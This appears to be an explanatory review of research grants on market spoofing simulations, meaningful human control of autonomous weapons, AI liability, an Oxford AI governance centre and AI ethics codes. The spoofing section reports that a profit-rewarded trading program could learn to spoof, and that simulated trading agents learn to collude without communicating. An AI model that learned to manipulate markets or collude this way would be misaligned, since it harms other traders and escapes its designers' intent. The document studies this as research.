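One weakness is *spoofing*. An exchange's order book shows the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. A trader who owns 1,000 shares and wants a better price can place large buy orders, slightly below the current price, that they intend to cancel. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. If the price rises from $20.00 to $20.10, the spoofer sells, cancels the false orders and gains $100.

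In 2017 Xintong Wang and Wellman published *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, which simulated this practice. Each simulated trader received imperfect information about a share's underlying value, which changed over time, and also had private reasons to buy or sell. Some traders ignored the order book, so only those who used it to estimate which prices people would accept could be fooled.

Wang and Wellman did not decide in advance how many traders would use each strategy, because spoofing might change that number. They ran the market with many different mixtures, recorded the average profits, and looked for mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let s be the share of traders who read the order book:

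| | Profit of readers | Profit of others | Share of readers when profits are equal | Profit at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spoofer | 10 − 4s | 7 + 2s | 50% | 8.0 |
| Spoofer present | 8.5 − 4s | 7 + 2s | 25% | 7.5 |

In this example, spoofing directly harms only the traders who read the order book. But some of them stop reading it, which makes prices less informative and hurts the other traders too.

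The real simulations had the same pattern. Without spoofing, reading the order book was profitable and made the market work better. A spoofer could push prices in the direction it wanted. Once traders had adjusted to spoofing, fewer of them used the order book, and their total gains from trade were generally lower. In most of the simulated markets, some traders kept using the order book because the information was still worth having, so the market could still be spoofed. Traders' caution is therefore not enough to end spoofing, which is a good argument for detection and enforcement. The size of the effect depends on how realistic the simulated traders are, and they had only two basic strategies.

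In a listed 2016 paper on the ethics of trading agents, Wellman and Uday Rajan considered who should be responsible for the agents' actions. They argued that as trading programs become more autonomous, regulators will need clearer legal limits and better ways to enforce them. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. A program rewarded only for profit could learn to place and cancel orders in the same pattern even if none of its designers intended it to.

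Wellman's group continued to study spoofing for several years, including ways for exchanges and traders to make it less profitable. Other economists have since found that simulated trading programs can learn to avoid competing with each other without communicating. Their work uses a different model and is independent of Wellman's, but it supports his view that harmful trading strategies can emerge from learning alone.

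## Autonomous weapons, liability and AI governance

When a trading program learns to break a rule without being told to, regulators have to decide who is responsible, and the question is more urgent when the program controls a weapon. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study *meaningful human control*, the proposed requirement that people keep real judgement over a weapon's use of force. Peter Asaro of The New School in New York received $116,974 to study liability for autonomous machines in general. Three other grants paid for a policy centre at Oxford, work on a code of ethics, and a series of workshops. The five grants totalled about $2.06 million, or 31 percent of the round.

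### Control before, during and after an attack

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Roff studied these weapons with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. Their main product was a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), which credits the grant. It starts from the claims that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

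They then listed what human control over a technology depends on:

- The technology is predictable and reliable, and its users can find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while that information is still current, and someone or something can intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for the outcome.

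People have to meet these conditions at different times. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that delegates at the UN talks often mentioned, is a useful test case. It circles over an area until it detects a radar signal it recognises as a target, then dives into the source.

| Stage | What control requires | What this means for a Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Designers, buyers and trainers make the weapon's behaviour predictable | They find out which signals it will attack, and whether a civilian radar could resemble one |
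| During | A commander makes a legal judgement about each attack | She learns which radars and civilians are in the area, and limits how far and how long the weapon searches |
| After | Investigators can hold people to account | They establish whether a wrong strike came from her decision, bad intelligence or a fault in the weapon |

The limits on area and time matter most. Article 36 (2016) argued in a companion paper that a weapon is less predictable when it operates over a larger area or for longer in equally complex surroundings. Suppose radars that the commander doesn't know about switch on at a rate of one per 50 square kilometres per hour. If the Harpy searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes, she can expect an average of 0.05 such radars to switch on. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, she can expect four. She has a good idea of what the same weapon will hit only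 in the first case.

The legal argument depends on the word "attack". The Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target and take precautions to protect civilians. The advocacy group Article 36 pointed out that these rules place the duty on people. A machine that fires at heat patterns typical of tanks is carrying out a process, and the commander who expects that process to be lawful is the one applying the law. Roff and Moyes concluded that each attack requires a new human judgement, and that a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough.

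But nobody has defined where one attack ends and another begins. If a commander launches ten Harpys over 1,000 square kilometres, she may be making one attack or ten, since a single attack can involve several strikes on several targets. Roff and Moyes acknowledged this and worried that militaries would stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever their new weapons could do. They wanted a requirement for human control to prevent that. Their worry is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be, which they regarded as a political choice.

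### A survey of existing weapons

The project's other product was a database of weapons already in use. Roff looked at the largest arms manufacturers in the five biggest exporting countries (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France) and recorded what their weapons could do without a person. *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (Kumar, 2016) gives a total of 284 systems, while the project's slides, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), give 256 "to date".

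Roff coded most capabilities as present or absent and combined them into three scores between 0 and 1. *Self-mobility* covers movement, navigation, homing and staying in an area. *Self-direction* covers finding, identifying and ranking targets. *Self-determination* covers setting or changing goals, learning, sharing information and deciding to attack. The index gave some capabilities more weight than others. If the weights were equal, a missile that can move and home in on a target, but can't navigate or stay in an area, would score 0.5 for self-mobility.

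Most "smart" weapons scored highly on the first two measures, and few if any had much self-determination. Some of the capabilities that worry people are not new. Homing missiles, for example, had been in service for decades, according to Popular Science's account of the survey, *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*. Roff saw a trend towards systems that learn and can take on vaguer tasks. In a later paper, summarised in Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016), she argued that weapons able to learn would be unacceptable because commanders could not know their likely effects.

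The survey gave diplomats many more examples than the two or three they had been using. It relied on public information, so it could not include secret capabilities. It also recorded what a weapon can do rather than how soldiers use it, and the Harpy example suggests that control depends heavily on use.

### What the grant added to the phrase

The idea of meaningful human control predates the grant. Roff herself wrote, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, that Moyes coined the phrase in 2013. In May 2014, Moyes took part in a meeting on the concept convened by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, whose *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* drew on that meeting. CNAS, an American think tank, devoted a working paper to the concept in March 2015. According to Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful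 human control* (2015), it was already a key feature of the UN discussions in April 2015, three months before FLI chose the winners.

Some of the content also predated the joint project. Moyes's first version already required adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability. The joint project added more detailed requirements for the technology and for timely intervention, and divided the requirements into stages before, during and after the fighting. It also paid for expert meetings and the database. These contributions refined a concept that had already caught on.

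### The UN talks up to November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland were early supporters of requiring human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. Supporters argue that machines cannot make the judgements the law of war requires, such as whether harm to civilians would be excessive, and that nobody may be accountable when a machine judges wrongly. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) added that humans had until then made the decisions about life and death.

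Opponents of a treaty reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016) reported the British government's position that no new law was necessary, and disputed it. States also review new weapons for legality before using them, but Article 36 argued that autonomy could change the meaning of the legal terms those reviews use. If "attack" comes to cover a week of independent operation over a whole province, a weapon could pass review because autonomous weapons had broadened the term.

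The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from a 2012 Pentagon directive, to "meaningful human control". The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* pointed out that this wording leaves open what is appropriate. Roff argued in a December 2016 paper that the two phrases meant essentially the same thing, because both make people rather than weapons responsible for obeying the law. Canada's defence department supported the paper, which also drew on a workshop from the FLI project.

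Both phrases can be criticized as vague. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Article 36 replied that any other adjective, such as "effective" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until states agreed on what kind of control they wanted. Scharre (2017) likewise told UN delegates that the specific term mattered less than working out why humans should be involved. Article 36's reply was reasonable in 2016, when the aim was to start a negotiation, but it has become weaker each year that states have failed to agree on the details.

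Roff was disappointed too. After a 2024 conference in Vienna, she wrote that she had seen little clarity come from a decade of debate. She thought many people wrongly took control to mean physical control, with a person pulling the trigger for every shot. No one has physical control of an arrow after releasing it. A rule that required a person to fire each shot could also favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous weapon. She used "control" to mean human rules and procedures. This definition is more coherent, but it also makes it easier for a military to claim that it already complies.

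Official texts have only partly adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". The 11 guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 refer to human responsibility and human–machine interaction, but don't use the phrase. Later drafts from the CCW's expert group used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the rival terms "judgement" and "control". The drafts also included limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, similar to those Roff and Moyes had proposed. Many other organisations had recommended such limits by then, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of the project's influence.

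In 2026 the expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to use these elements to negotiate a new protocol within a year. By the middle of the review conference that November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate them (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), agreeing only to continue work for two more years (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

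The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal that most members support. A clearer definition of human control would not have changed that. Roff's ideas may have had more effect inside the American military. She served as an expert adviser to the project that drafted the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. This follow-on work was about AI in general.

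### Harm that nobody could foresee

Roff and Moyes hoped to avoid gaps in accountability by treating weapons as tools and holding commanders responsible for how they use them. Roff had also compared advanced weapons to the dolphins and other marine mammals that navies use to find mines. An officer who fails to train or care for these animals properly can be guilty of neglect of duty, even though she did not choose what the animal did. Asaro's project addressed the harder case, in which everyone was careful and the machine still caused harm.

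His listed paper, *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2016), has the same theme as his proposal on the Future of Life Institute page. An autonomous system may behave in ways that its makers and users cannot predict, and a court cannot hold the system itself responsible because it is not a legal person. Suppose a woman tells a shopping program to find unusual presents for under $50, and it buys a stolen painting. The painting's owner has suffered a loss, but the woman did not intend to buy stolen goods, which matters in criminal law, and the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, which is usually a defence against negligence.

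Asaro planned to survey the existing legal approaches and recommend new ones. The main options are familiar from other areas of law, and they differ in who pays:

- *Negligence* makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the victim bears the cost of unforeseeable harm.
- *Strict liability* makes the maker or owner pay even if it did nothing wrong, as the law in many places does with dangerous animals.
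- *Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund* spreads the cost across everyone who makes or uses such machines.
- *Legal personhood* would let a victim sue the machine, which would need money of its own to pay.

Suppose 10,000 household robots each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $50,000 of damage that nobody could have foreseen. Under a negligence rule, about ten people a year lose $50,000 each. Under strict liability or compulsory insurance, the same losses add $50 a year to the cost of each robot. Spreading the losses this way seems clearly fairer, and it gives makers a reason to look for dangers they would otherwise have no duty to find.

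The calculation is weak because it depends on someone knowing the 1 in 1,000 figure. Insurers can estimate it for robots that cause many small accidents, but not for a new system that might cause one enormous accident. Liability also cannot fully compensate for or deter harm that exceeds the company's assets. Legal personhood for machines looks like the worst option, because owners could avoid liability for risky machines by assigning it to a legal person with few assets, and a judgment against a machine deters no one unless its owner also loses money.

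Asaro gave several talks on liability in 2016 and promised a book-length publication with recommendations for policymakers, but it does not appear to have come out. In a reform with no known connection to Asaro's project, the European Union revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they still have to show that the product was defective. That may be hard when a system works as designed but causes unexpected harm.

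### The Oxford centre and its successors

Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million to create a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that would design policies for very capable AI before anyone built it. He argued in his proposal that policy had often come after the technology in earlier cases, such as nuclear fission. Because some safety measures might take decades to put in place, he argued, governments should not wait.

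Bostrom ran the resulting Strategic AI Research Centre from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), his existing institute at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute page lists two workshops by the centre. One covered the control of advanced AI, international politics, and the prospects for a joint project modelled on the International Space Station. The other covered policies for responsible development. Its participants looked for weaknesses in the centre's research agenda and then in global security, and held a session with Open Philanthropy on what large funders might support. The page does not report any policy from either workshop.

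The best-known publication is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). It appeared soon after the founding of OpenAI, which had promised to share its research. Bostrom asked whether such openness is good for the world and distinguished several things a developer can be open about, including its source code, scientific results, data, capabilities, safety methods and goals.

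He thought openness would be mostly beneficial in the short term. More people can use a program if its developer gives it away, and others can build on published research instead of repeating it. Openness may also make it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI, or the power it brings, for itself.

He worried most about the period just before someone builds very advanced AI. If the leading developer is 12 months ahead of its rivals and proper safety testing takes six, it can do the tests and still finish first. But if it has published its code and methods, its lead may be only two months, and the same tests would put it four months behind a rival that skips them. Openness about code and science could therefore make it impossible to take safety precautions and still win. Openness about safety methods doesn't have this drawback, since it makes precautions easier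 for everyone, and openness about goals can help rivals trust each other.

The argument assumes that the leader would use its extra time for safety. A careless or malicious leader would not, and in that case a closer race might be better than an easy win for that leader. Bostrom also noted that the answer depends partly on whose interests count. Openness probably speeds up progress, which helps people alive today who would otherwise die before the benefits arrive. But someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about a delay of a few years.

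Similar arguments appear in much of the current dispute over whether companies should release their models' *weights* (the numbers a network learns in training). Supporters of release emphasise wider access and independent scrutiny, and critics emphasise misuse and the loss of control. Misuse is more prominent in this dispute than in Bostrom's analysis. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best models secret, so their secrecy is not evidence that the paper persuaded them.

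The centre's name soon fell out of use, but the research continued. By 2018 FHI had a Governance of AI Program, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The program left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe later went to DeepMind, and Miles Brundage, another FHI researcher, went to OpenAI to work on policy. At Cambridge, a separate Leverhulme Trust grant funded the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016.

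FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy barred it from raising money or hiring from 2020 onward, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The closure resulted from an administrative conflict, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the research.

The round's largest grant seems to have paid for an existing group to spend more time on AI policy when very few people worked on it. At $100,000 per researcher per year, it would have covered 15 years of work by one person. FLI also lists "Safely Interruptible Agents", co-written by FHI's Stuart Armstrong, among the round's results. The money may have helped to start the field of AI governance a little sooner, and the independent centre is the best evidence for this. But FHI was ten years old and had other funders, and Open Philanthropy suspected that at least some of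 the policy and strategy grants paid for work that would have happened anyway. The same $1.5 million could have funded about 12 more projects of median size, so it is hard to say that the grant was especially good value.

### A code of ethics and the Hastings workshops

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, received $125,000 to work with the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington towards a code of ethics for AI researchers. They took medicine as their model because medical researchers expect to consider ethical questions whenever they plan a study. They chose to examine medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading, and also planned to ask whether a code could reduce the risks of future research on superintelligence.

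Boddington wrote both of the project's listed papers. One discusses what is distinctive about AI ethics and what that implies for ethical codes. The other is a commentary on the Principles of Robotics, a set of guidelines from a British research funding council. Her 2017 book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about how to write a good code and why this is difficult.

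Medicine may also be a misleading model for AI. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence, and a hospital's ethics committee can stop a study before it begins. AI researchers need no licence, and many work for companies that can ignore an outside code. Several organisations have since written principles for AI, including FLI itself and the engineering association IEEE, but there is no clear evidence that any of them adopted the Oxford team's proposals.

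Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, received $180,000 for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. He thought researchers in different fields were unknowingly repeating each other's work. The first workshop, in April 2016, had 25 participants, including representatives of IEEE, the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who had their own FLI grants, were co-chairs with Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant. The second workshop, planned for that autumn, was meant to recruit leading scientists who had not yet worked on safety.

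Wallach promised a special report, a journal issue and two public symposia. In 2019 he and Marchant proposed new national and international bodies to coordinate the governance of AI and robotics. The proposal built on the workshops' theme and on an idea they had published in 2015. IEEE and the Navy's research office attended the workshops, which shows that the organisers could reach influential institutions, but no government or professional body is known to have based a rule on the workshops' conclusions.
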